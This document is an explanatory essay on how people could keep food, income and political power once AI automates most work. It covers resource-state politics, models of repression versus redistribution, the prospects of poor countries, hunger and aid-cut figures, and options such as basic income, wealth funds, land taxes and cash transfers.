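Norway already had competitive elections and a welfare state when it discovered a large oil field in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) presents a model in which leaders have little incentive to create limits on their own power if those limits weren't in place before the government came to rely on resource money. On this view, today's democracies would start the age of AI in a better position than most oil states did.

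But Norway has always needed its taxpayers. Its oil fund covers only about a quarter of government spending, and most of the rest comes from taxes on people and ordinary businesses. So we can't tell from Norway's success whether a democracy could last if its people had no income to tax.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions, and they ended up very differently. *From Rents to Welfare*, by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, compares them. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s and have had autocratic rulers, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money. Oman had a head start, since it began exporting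 oil in the 1960s and Equatorial Guinea became a major producer only in the 1990s. But 15 years of oil money should have been enough to save many more children in Equatorial Guinea.

Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on what rulers feared. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion and needed public support to survive. Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable movement. Saudi Arabia's rulers also became more generous when worried. After the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, the king announced about $130 billion in new spending, including money for housing and the unemployed. He also announced 60,000 new jobs in the ministry that controls the police.

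Qatar, which Barnett and colleagues offer as a model, relies on migrants' work to support its citizens, so a government can provide for people because they are citizens, even if it does not need their work. But Qatar shares an enormous income among only a few hundred thousand citizens, and its rulers still have reasons to keep them content.

Venezuela only partly fits Wiens's model. It was already a major oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958, and it held competitive elections for four decades. After 1999, elected leaders took control of the courts and other institutions that could have restrained them. Oil revenue collapsed in the 2010s, and millions of Venezuelans went hungry or left the country. Having such institutions before the revenue arrives seems to help, but some countries have built them afterward, and others have lost them.

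### What votes can do on their own

Gaining the vote seems to bring people benefits even when their economic usefulness hasn't changed. American states gave women the vote in different years, which let the economist Grant Miller compare the effects across states. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), he found that after women gained the vote, local spending on public health rose by about a third and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent.

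*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) reports a similar finding from Brazil. Many people who read poorly had been accidentally casting invalid paper ballots. When electronic machines made voting easier, more of their votes counted. Governments then spent more on health care, and less-educated mothers had fewer underweight babies.

This is good evidence that a vote can protect someone without a job. But in both countries, the governments that responded to voters still needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, many of whom expected the government to respect elections. We have no example of a democracy whose leaders could ignore an election without consequences.

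### Protest, disruption and repression

Trammell and Patel doubt that people would have to remain useful to remain powerful. They argue that power can lie in "being necessary for production or in being sufficient for destruction." AI might enable more people to cause serious harm, even if they have no job. Trammell and Patel don't want people to extort the rich, but they think a society with some imagination could spread power widely enough to give everyone a say. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get from physical work and can now get at the gym.

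Duvenaud expects governments to restrict people's freedoms if many no longer have jobs. Governments can tolerate road blockades and civil disobedience now, he says, because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing but free time, such protests might bring down the state. Governments would also lose an economic reason to let people move around and go about their business without permission.

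Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model the choice between sharing and repression. In their model the state represents the owners of capital, and workers are more likely to revolt when owners earn a lot compared with workers. The probability that the regime survives is

P = (1/β) × (labor share / capital share)

where β measures how much workers gain from joining a successful revolt. If β is 2, the regime has a 75 percent chance of surviving when workers get 60 percent of income, but only a 12.5 percent chance when they get 20 percent.

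The owners can reduce the risk of revolt by automating less, sharing more or paying for repression. Sharing gets more expensive as automation widens the gap between owners and workers, while repression always costs the same fraction of output. So as capital accumulates, the owners come to prefer repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. This is a problem for Trammell and Patel because, in the model, a stronger threat is more expensive to buy off, which makes repression more attractive.

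Governments have used both repression and compensation. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the Mexican state repressed people who feared losing mining jobs to machines, while American authorities found new ways to compensate coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943. Brazil used both approaches after land protests in the 1990s. The United States depended on its miners' coal, which gave them an advantage that unneeded workers would lack.

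In another version of the model, the country starts as a democracy. Once there is enough capital, the owners prefer a coup if

τ > 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

where τ is the tax rate under democracy, R is the share of output that repression costs, and χ is the probability that it fails. If repression costs 30 percent of output and fails 5 percent of the time, owners will put up with taxes of up to 33.5 percent. If cheap surveillance and robot police bring the cost down to 5 percent, they will put up with less than 10 percent.

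That is still far more than it might take to keep people alive. Owners in this example would gain nothing by overthrowing a democracy that taxed 1 or 2 percent of output to feed everyone. But the voters in the model always choose the highest tax they can collect, so they would need a believable way to promise to keep it low.

A repressive state might feed people too, because hungry people are harder to control. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it so that the poor could keep earning their food. The model doesn't include a minimum that workers need to survive, so it can't show whether owners who chose repression would let people starve.

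### Soldiers who can't refuse

A ruler with an automated army might not have to worry about a hungry crowd, as Vespasian did in Rome. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human police and soldiers protect the public because they can refuse particular orders and because a government that treats their families and neighbors too badly risks a coup. In Petrograd in 1917, protests over bread grew into a revolution that ended the tsar's rule within days, after soldiers ordered to stop the crowds joined them. Human soldiers don't always refuse, as the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 showed. But machines that obeyed their commanders would never refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they started.

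In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments, and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns often win because workers, officials and soldiers stop cooperating with the government. If machines did all of those jobs, a government could ignore much larger protests than it can now.

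Armed robots therefore threaten elections as well as protests. Leaders who lose an election usually leave office, partly because they can't count on soldiers and officials to keep obeying them. If one person controlled all the robots, that check would be gone. It might survive if courts, legislatures and rival commanders each controlled some of the robots, or if engineers built the robots to refuse illegal orders.

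People would have the best chance of getting governments to provide for them before automation was complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. While machines still needed human electricians, programmers and soldiers, those people could interrupt that advance by refusing to work. Once machines could do those jobs too, a strike would not hurt the owners.

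## What would happen to people in countries that own few machines?

People in rich democracies could vote for a share of what the machines produced, but a garment worker in Bangladesh has no vote in the United States, and her own government would have little to tax. Low-income countries typically collect little more than a tenth of their output in taxes, compared with about a third in rich countries. If a country produces $1,000 per person a year and collects 12 percent of it, its government has about 33 cents a day per person for schools, clinics, police and everything else.

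People in poor countries also own few shares, and many of these countries pay for imports largely by selling their people's work. Their workers make clothes for export, answer phones for foreign companies, or migrate and send money home. Barnett and colleagues imagine robots replacing Qatar's migrant workers, whose pay now supports families in Nepal, India and Bangladesh.

### The end of catch-up growth

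For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, according to Trammell and Patel. Poor countries had many workers and few machines, so importing equipment and better methods raised output quickly. Under full automation, an investor choosing a factory site would care about power, safety and taxes, but would have no reason to look for workers.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could therefore stop poor countries from catching up, or even make them poorer than they are now. In their model, a poor country owns no capital and exports only the products of its labor. World output follows Barnett's formula without the terms for land and technology:

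Y = K^α L^(1−α)

The wage is (1 − α)Y/L, where α is capital's share of income. The wage also determines how much the country can import. An invention that lets capital do more of the work raises α.

Suppose the world has twice as much capital as labor, in the model's units, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.6. World output grows by 15 percent, but the wage and the poor country's total income both fall by 23 percent. The same rise in α would raise wages if the world had more than 7.6 times as much capital as labor, because labor would then be very scarce. The units are arbitrary, so we can't tell from the model which case the real world is in.

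Korinek and Stiglitz add that the loss might not last. Higher profits encourage owners to build more capital, which normally lifts wages above their old level. But scarce land can hold wages down permanently, as Barnett also argues, and if machines can replace workers completely, landowners get all the long-run gains.

Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they start with. Incomes would be very unequal, but no one would necessarily starve. Suppose wages are zero, capital earns 30 percent a year everywhere, and a rich country has $200,000 of capital per person while a poor one has $4,000. Their incomes per person are then $60,000 and $1,200. If both invest the same fraction of income, both grow, and the rich country stays 50 times as rich.

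The poor country can't invest the same fraction, though, because its people have to eat. If each of them spends $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, they have only $105 left to invest. If they keep spending $1,095 a year and invest the rest, they will still have about $70,000 each after 20 years. A country that starts with $3,400 per person earns only $1,020, so it has to sell some of its capital every year and runs out in the eleventh year. To avoid running out, a country has to start with at least $3,650 per person, the amount that yields $1,095 a year.

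The poorest countries have only a few thousand dollars' worth of machines, buildings and roads per person, and much of that would not earn a 30 percent return. Small differences at the start could therefore matter a great deal. These figures are also averages, and people who own nothing could starve in either country.

### A country that sells clothes and buys food

An imaginary country of 20 million people sews two billion garments a year for foreign brands, which supply the cloth and pay $2 per garment for the sewing. Then machines become able to sew a garment for 50 cents. The factories must match that price to keep their customers, so their workers have to accept much lower pay. AI also takes over the country's call-center work.

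| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Earned from sewing | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Earned from call centers | 1.0 | 0 |
| Earned from coffee, minerals and migrants' pay | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Needed for food imports | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Needed for fuel and fertilizer imports | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Left for medicine, machinery and other imports | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The country now earns $2 billion abroad but needs $3 billion for food, fuel and fertilizer alone. Its government can raise taxes in local currency, but foreign grain sellers want dollars. As dollars get scarce, the local currency loses value and imported food becomes more expensive, just as garment workers' pay collapses. The workers eat less, which shrinks the food import bill until the country can pay it.

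If automated farms abroad cut the price of imported food by a third, the country would be short $0.5 billion instead of $1 billion. It could borrow for a while, but lenders would doubt that it could repay them. A gift of $50 per person each year would cover the full $1 billion.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe a similar textile exporter whose workers fall below subsistence. They also warn that AI could hurt countries that buy food with oil money by helping the rest of the world use less oil. A government can tax the people who gain from a new technology to compensate those who lose when both groups live in its country, but no government can do that for the whole world.

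### Does a rich world feed everyone now?

The world produces roughly $60 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, and a healthy diet costs $4.28 on the same basis. About 645 million people nevertheless went hungry in 2025, or 7.8 percent of humanity, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). Africa had 309 million of them, a fifth of its population. The number of people who couldn't afford a healthy diet, which includes people who get enough calories, was 2.69 billion.

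The share of people who are hungry has fallen for three years in a row, from 8.6 percent in 2022. But the number of hungry people is about 50 million higher than in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero, Food and Agriculture Organization's Chief Economist* (2026). Torero gave a range of 608 to 696 million for 2025, so the one-year fall of 14 million is well within the estimate's uncertainty.

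The world could easily afford to do better. Buying every hungry person an entire healthy diet would cost about $1 trillion a year, or 0.6 percent of world output, excluding delivery. Emergency aid is far cheaper. The World Food Programme (2026), the UN's food aid agency, plans to help 91 million people in 2027 for just over $12 billion, about $132 each. At that rate, reaching everyone in a food crisis would cost $35 billion, although emergency rations don't end hunger and some of these people would be much harder to reach.

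### War, weather and lack of income

Some of this hunger has causes other than rich countries' unwillingness to pay. *Two-thirds of global hunger concentrated in 10 conflict-hit countries* (Mishra, 2026) reports that 266 million people in 47 countries faced acute hunger, a sudden and severe lack of food, in 2025. Monitors confirmed famine that year in Gaza and parts of Sudan. The European Commission's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) attributes the most extreme hunger mainly to fighting and restrictions on aid workers' access.

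| Main cause of acute hunger, 2025 | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|
| War and violence | 19 | 147.4 million |
| Extreme weather | 16 | 87.5 million |
| Economic shocks | 12 | 29.8 million |

These figures, from Caribbeanet Roundup, list a single main cause for each country. Everyone who is hungry in a country at war is counted as a victim of war, even if their main problem is that their wages no longer buy enough food. Bad weather can also destroy people's incomes, as the drought in Wollo did.

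Still, more money alone would not have prevented hunger in Gaza. Hunger eased there after the October 2025 ceasefire allowed more aid in, according to The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East* (2026). In Sudan, UN agencies warned in November 2026 that famine threatened 13 areas if fighting intensified and aid workers lost access. Even if robots made grain almost free, soldiers surrounding a town could keep it out.

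The 645 million are a better guide to what might happen to people whose work lost its value. Nearly all of them live outside famine zones, and many can't grow or buy enough food. Western Asia was the only region where Torero saw a clear rise in hunger in 2025. He blamed mainly war and displacement, but also falling currencies and dependence on imported food, two problems the imaginary garment exporter shares.

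### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent to $174.3 billion in 2025, the largest fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Humanitarian aid, which pays for emergency food and shelter, fell by 35.8 percent.

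Donors cut aid even though their economies grew by 1.7 percent that year. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall another 6.9 percent in 2026, with food aid dropping to 44.5 percent below its 2024 level. If donors kept giving the same share of national income as in 2025, total aid would rise by 1.4 percent instead.

The Associated Press found that children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia had died after cuts to food rations and nutrition programs (Business Day, *What to know about USAID and deadly effect of US foreign aid*, 2026). The U.S. government denies that closing USAID, its aid agency, has caused any deaths. It also says other countries should provide more of the aid, but 26 of the 34 donors in the OECD's figures cut their aid in 2025.

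Nobody has counted the deaths worldwide. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) estimates that the fall in American spending may have caused between 500,000 and 1 million deaths. The estimate rises to between 670,000 and 1.6 million when based on the fall in money committed rather than spent. A study in *The Lancet* projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Insists 'Zero' Children Died From USAID Cuts* (2026). These modeled figures include deaths from disease, so we can't use them to work out how many people starved. We may never know the true number, partly because many of the people who recorded deaths lost their jobs in the cuts.

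Hunger fell worldwide in 2025 despite cuts to aid. Torero thinks it might have fallen much further without the cuts, and that their effects will take time to appear. Around 1970, roughly a third of people in developing countries were undernourished. Most of the improvement since then came from better harvests and higher incomes, especially in Asia, rather than from aid.

That history is a reason for optimism as long as poor countries can keep growing by putting their people to work. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right, full automation would end that kind of growth, and many more people would need help from governments that have just shown they can withdraw it quickly.

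### Would small farms protect people?

Hundreds of millions of people grow much of their own food, so a collapse in wages would not take away everything they eat. But farming protects them poorly even now. According to the United Nations, about 30 percent of rural people have trouble getting enough good food, compared with 22 percent of people in cities. Many small farmers run out of food before the next harvest and have to buy more, often with money from a relative's job in the city. Many also have no formal title to their land, which would make it easier for someone to take it if it became valuable.

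Cheap AI could make these farms more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that poor countries could use it to improve farming and services as factory exports decline. If a farmer harvests 1.5 tonnes of maize from a hectare, and phone advice about seeds, pests and planting dates raises that by a fifth, the extra 300 kilograms would contain enough calories to feed an adult for more than a year. She could benefit without selling anything to a machine's owner, and copying the software costs almost nothing. She would gain less if she couldn't afford the seed or fertilizer it recommended.

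Medical advice has the same limitation. AI might recognize malaria from a description of the symptoms, but the patient still needs pills. The OECD projects that aid for malaria control will fall by as much as 59.6 percent between 2024 and 2026. IBTimes UK reports that a government clinic in Gabat, South Sudan, had no antibiotics or running water when the journalist Nicholas Kristof visited.

### Minerals, sunlight and land

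Some poor countries have copper, cobalt, empty land or strong sunlight, which might be valuable in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centers in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. But they doubt that natural resources could close the gap between countries, because these resources account for only about 5 percent of world income and often belong to foreigners. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

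A small share of the world's resource income could still prevent hunger. Suppose the countries where the poorest 800 million people live receive a tenth of that income, and foreign owners take half of what they receive. The countries would keep 0.25 percent of world output, about $450 billion a year, or $1.50 per person per day. In an economy ten times as large, the same share would be $15 a day.

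Getting that money to hungry people is harder, as it has been with Equatorial Guinea's oil wealth. Minerals are also very unevenly spread, so a country without any would get nothing from its neighbor's copper. Sunlight is more common, which makes it less valuable to each country that has it. If one country charged a data-center company high rent for desert land, the company could build in another country's desert.

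### Payments from countries where recipients can't vote

Growth would make foreign aid easier to afford. Donors gave 0.26 percent of their national income in 2025. If their economies grew tenfold and they kept giving the same share, they would give about $1.7 trillion a year, more than five times the $318 billion that ending extreme poverty might cost today. Ending it would cost more if billions of people had lost their wages, though donors could also give a slightly larger share of their income.

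Their record gives little reason to count on even that share. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than that in 2025, according to the OECD. If all the donors had met the target, aid would have been about $470 billion. A government that misses the target faces no penalty, and the people abroad who suffer as a result can't vote it out.

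Donors give more when they expect to benefit themselves. In 2025 they gave Ukraine $44.9 billion, including money from EU institutions, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Automation would remove some of the reasons for helping poor countries, such as the need for the cheap goods they supply. Rich countries would still want to prevent epidemics and wars abroad, but aid given for those reasons might not go to the hungriest people.

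If many donors shared the cost, losing one would be less disastrous. The United States provided two-thirds of the main donors' food aid in 2024, so its cuts were very hard to replace. Elon Musk, who led the government cost-cutting drive that helped dismantle USAID, argued that private foundations had enough money to step in. But after the cuts, Action Against Hunger, a charity that treats malnourished children, had to scale back more than 40 percent of its nutrition sites, according to Nutrition Insight's *SOFI 2026* (2026).

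The European Union's payments to its poorer members have been much steadier than foreign aid, and in some countries they have exceeded 2 percent of national income a year. But those countries help write the EU's budget and can veto the long-term plan behind it, while an aid recipient such as South Sudan has no veto over American or German spending.

A poor country could also try to raise money that doesn't depend on a donor's goodwill. Korinek and Stiglitz want international rules that let each country tax digital business done within its borders. Such a tax would help most in countries where people buy a lot of AI services. If the garment exporter's people spent $200 million a year on them, a 10 percent tax would bring in $20 million, far less than the $1 billion the country lacks.

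Shares in foreign companies could bring in more, and foreign parliaments wouldn't have to approve the dividends each year. But the country would still depend on foreign courts and governments to respect its ownership. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held there, and millions of Afghans went hungry that winter.

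## Which arrangements could secure people's food and income?

The warehouse worker could get the $160 a month she lacks from a charity, a government or shares. These sources differ in who could take the money away. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main proposals by how much control people would have over the machines and companies that produce their income.

Arrangements for securing people's food and income differ in how much control they give the recipients. Charity gives them none. Under a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, they can vote for politicians who tax the owners of capital. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out the dividends, while universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals. People have the most control when each person owns particular machines and has a switch that can shut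 them down. Universal basic services provide free food and housing, for example, instead of cash, but leave the same people in control as a basic income does.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who could stop it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Rich owners | Any large donor | Donors lose interest or fall out |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers, mostly owners of capital | The government | Prices outrun the payment, or the tax base moves abroad |
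| Universal basic services | The same taxpayers | The government, or the officials who run the services | Quality slips, or supplies don't arrive |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Companies the state partly owns | The government, or countries where the companies operate | Politicians spend the income on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Companies that people partly own | Courts or governments that stop enforcing ownership | People sell or lose their shares |
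| Capital with off switches | Machines that people own | Anyone who can seize the machines or disable the switches | Companies replace machines faster than people can shut them down |

Even charity could in principle be a stable source of income. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who need one another's cooperation and cooperate only with those who make a yearly gift to everyone else. Taxes already work somewhat like this, since each rich citizen helps pay for the courts that force the others to pay. But a quarrel among the owners could end the gifts, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on them.

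Basic income and basic services differ most when prices rise. If the rent on the worker's room goes up by $200, a fixed payment no longer covers it, whereas a government that had promised her a room would have to pay the increase. But officials would decide where she lived and what she ate, and they could let the food get worse without announcing a cut. A cash payment that rose with rents and food prices would give her most of the same protection against rising prices.

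A fund has an advantage over a tax if companies move abroad, because a company that leaves may stop paying taxes but still owes dividends to its shareholders, including the state. Universal basic capital would give shares directly to people, who might then sell them. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and much of Russian industry ended up with a few rich investors. Limits on selling would help, like the American rule that stops people from borrowing against their future Social Security. Children born after the handout would also need shares of their own.

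Trammell and Ho ask why the state should buy shares for people who could buy them with their basic income. One reason is that people might save too little, because they are used to a world where they can go back to work. Widely spread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. Finally, a big fund can invest in private firms that don't take small investors.

Off switches are meant to replace strikes as a source of leverage. Trammell and Ho offer them mainly to illustrate what strong control would look like, and admit that destructive devices in critical infrastructure would be very dangerous if badly designed. The threat of using them might also be weaker than the threat of a strike, because someone who shuts down her own machine loses her income. If machines can double their number in a year, companies could replace a tenth of them in about two months, but a person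 with no savings would run out of food before then.

### Taxes when there are no wages

Basic income and basic services need tax revenue, and governments now raise much of theirs from wages. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine what could replace that revenue at two stages of economic change. In the first, wages have shrunk but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, nearly all output is reinvested by AI systems or by a few owners who already have all they want.

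For the first stage they favor taxing consumption. A constant 25 percent tax on everything people buy is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because someone with $125 can then buy only $100 worth of goods. It doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend. The poor pay it too, so the warehouse worker's necessities would cost $1,125 a month instead of $900, and a payment meant to keep her alive would have to rise to match. But an owner who bought $1 million worth of goods a year would pay $250,000 in tax, enough to cover those necessities for 18 people.

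A consumption tax raises little if owners hardly spend. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people consume 60 of them, measured before tax. A 25 percent tax then raises 15 units. If people consume only 2 units and owners reinvest the other 98, the same tax raises half a unit.

At that point Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. Suppose $100 billion of machines would grow to $120 billion in a year. A 4 percent tax takes $4.8 billion and leaves $115.2 billion, so the next year's revenue is 15 percent higher. If people are less willing to accept low consumption now in exchange for more later, the best rate in the same example is about 11 percent.

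These rates are a poor guide to preventing hunger, because the model represents all of humanity as one person who never starves. A government with hungry citizens would have good reason to harvest more at first.

Proposals to tax AI directly fit the same scheme. A tax on the AI services that households buy is a consumption tax, and a tax on a company's robots or computers is a capital tax. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save the capital tax for the second stage because it discourages investment.

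Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to, so taxing inheritances probably discourages saving less than taxing people while they are alive. But the tax would raise very little if medicine let the rich live indefinitely.

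### How quickly capital could leave

High returns make capital much easier to move between countries. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has $100 million in each of two countries. If she earns 5 percent, she has only $10 million to redirect in the first year. If she earns 100 percent, she has $200 million, and putting all of it into the country with lower taxes leaves her with $300 million there and $100 million in the other.

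Capital can also leave a high-tax country without growth if it wears out quickly. If AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, an investor who stopped replacing her chips there would have about half as much capital in the country after two years.

Governments could agree on a common tax, and they have had some success against tax havens. The United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy after threatening foreign banks, in a 2010 law, with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. But the threat worked because Switzerland depended more on American business than America did on Swiss banks. Trammell and Patel fear that under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital could soon outgrow all the others combined, and nobody could then pressure it.

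Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax means that a machine must earn 10 percent before anyone will build it. People would then build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This objection is strong while most people still live on wages, but much weaker once wages have fallen to almost nothing, because the tax would then mainly slow growth in an economy that may already be enormously rich.

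### What a land tax could raise

Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns. The wheat field from the earlier example earns its owner $400 a year. If the government takes $300, she still makes $100 by keeping the field. If it demands $500, she loses $100 a year and will give the field up, and nobody else will want it.

The same limit applies to the whole world. If natural resources earn 5 percent of world income, a tax that took all of it would raise about $9 trillion a year, or about $3 a day per person, which is roughly the extreme poverty line. Trammell and Patel note that a tax could raise more if it included urban land. In practice, it would also be hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

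A land tax is well suited to preventing hunger because its revenue rises as land becomes scarce. If data centers bid the rent on the wheat field up to $20,000, the government can collect 50 times as much from it, just when people need more money for food. Korinek and Lockwood would extend the principle to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, mineral deposits and monopoly profits.

### Dividends in Alaska and Norway

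Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2025 the fund held $83 billion and the dividend was $1,000 a person, at a total cost of $685.3 million, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund therefore held about $121,000 for each recipient. If the state had paid out 5 percent of the fund, each recipient would have received about $6,000.

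The rest of the fund's income mostly pays for government. A formula set the dividend until 2016, when lawmakers faced a severe budget shortfall, according to the Juneau Independent. The Juneau Empire reports that the size of the payment has been a dominant issue in every legislative session since. In 2022 each Alaskan received $2,622 plus $662 for energy costs (Fortune, 2022). The fund was then worth $73.6 billion. Over the next three years the payment fell by 70 percent while the fund grew.

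In 2026 Alaska's legislature approved a $1,000 dividend plus a $200 energy payment, which Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, attributes to unexpectedly high oil prices during the Iran war. If the warehouse worker lived in Alaska, she would receive an average of $100 a month, not quite two-thirds of what she lacks.

Alaska's dividend shows that a payment to everyone can last for more than 40 years, but also that a legislature can cut it to spend the money on something else. Voters have some influence, since lawmakers have tended to approve bigger dividends in election years. But Alaskans live on wages and pensions, so a smaller dividend may mean giving up a vacation or a new set of tires. Their experience doesn't show how a legislature would treat people who had no other income, or how those people would vote.

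Norway's fund pays for public services instead of sending out cash, so Trammell and Ho consider it closer to universal basic services. The fund was worth roughly $2 trillion in late 2025, about $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend around 3 percent of it a year, or about $10,700 per person. This is almost what the warehouse worker needs, although living in Norway costs more. A public fund can be big enough to keep a whole population alive, but Norway built its fund by selling oil and gas to foreigners for decades. Most countries would have to buy shares with tax revenue.

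### Cash transfers in Kenya

The best evidence on whether cash prevents hunger comes from Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly paid for two large randomized trials. In the basic income trial, adults in 44 villages were promised about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages got the same amount for two years, and those in 71 others got about $500 at once. People in 100 comparison villages got nothing.

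Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), two of whom are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, report results from just before the pandemic in *Universal Basic Income*. People in the 12-year villages consumed about 5 percent more in total, and nearly all of the increase was food. Protein consumption rose by almost a quarter among those who ate the least protein. People in these villages worked as many hours as before, though more of them worked for themselves. Prices in nearby markets didn't clearly rise, but the estimates were too rough to rule out a meaningful increase.

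Researchers phoned the households in May and June 2020, during Kenya's lockdown. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports that 68 percent in the comparison villages had experienced hunger in the past month. Among people who had received transfers, the figure was 5 to 11 percentage points lower, and the 12-year payments helped most. The payments were supposed to cover basic needs, but they were not enough when other income fell. Even in the villages that did best, more than half of the people had gone hungry. Many recipients had used the money to start small businesses, whose extra profits disappeared in the lockdown.

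The second trial, reported in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), measured deaths among infants and young children. More than 10,500 poor households received one-time grants of $1,000, about 75 percent of a household's annual spending. The trial covered 653 villages, and those that received the money were chosen at random. The researchers later recorded over 100,000 births. Among households with a pregnancy while the payments were coming in, infant deaths fell by 48 percent, or about 19 per 1,000 births. Deaths before age five fell by 45 percent.

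Women in these households worked 24 fewer hours a week around the time of birth, ate better, and gave birth in hospitals more often. But the effect disappeared if the last payment arrived before the final three months of pregnancy, probably because most families had already spent it. This is a good reason to pay people every month, since many poor households would have nothing left of a yearly check like Alaska's by the time they needed it.

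These results are unusually strong evidence that income keeps people alive, but they don't show that cash would feed a country without wages. The recipients still farmed and traded, their cash came from donors abroad, and they bought food from a much larger economy in which most people got no transfers. If a government gave everyone cash while land for growing food was scarce, prices might rise and cancel part of the benefit.

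### Reserving land and energy for people

Governments could address land scarcity by reserving some land for food. In his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith calls for laws to ensure that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. He distinguishes this from the hard cap on data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates. A reserve would not limit AI's growth elsewhere.

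Growing enough grain for everyone would take 0.8 billion hectares, a sixth of the land that now produces food. If the law reserved that land for crops, data center operators could not bid up the rent. Farmers would also need a reserved supply of energy for fuel and fertilizer to maintain today's yields.

Owners of reserved land would want the rule repealed. If a hectare earned $400 as a wheat field and could earn $20,000 under solar panels, they would be giving up about $16 trillion a year worldwide, enough to justify heavy lobbying. But in an economy 50 times as large as today's, that sum is less than 0.2 percent of output, so a country that kept its reserve would barely fall behind one that didn't. Competition between countries is a much better argument against a hard cap, which could eliminate most of a country's growth.

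A reserve only keeps food cheap. The warehouse worker would still need money to buy it, so a reserve would have to be combined with one of the payments.

### Slowing or steering automation

People wouldn't need payments or reserves if their work stayed valuable. Korinek and Lockwood describe a proposal by Korinek and Stiglitz to tax machines that replace workers, so that firms develop tools that make workers more productive instead. The tax might be worth its cost while governments find it hard to redistribute income in other ways, but Korinek and Lockwood say it stops working once labor has lost most of its value. Governments could still steer research toward making food, housing and other necessities cheaper, which would help people whether or not they had jobs.

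Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to keep labor valuable permanently this way, because higher wages make it more profitable to replace workers with robots. Suppose a robot that can do a warehouse job costs $4,000 a month. No employer would rent one while the worker earns $3,000. If better tools raise her wage to $5,000, replacing her saves $1,000 a month. The government would then have to tax the robot at least $1,000 a month to protect her job, and raise the tax further as her wage rises.

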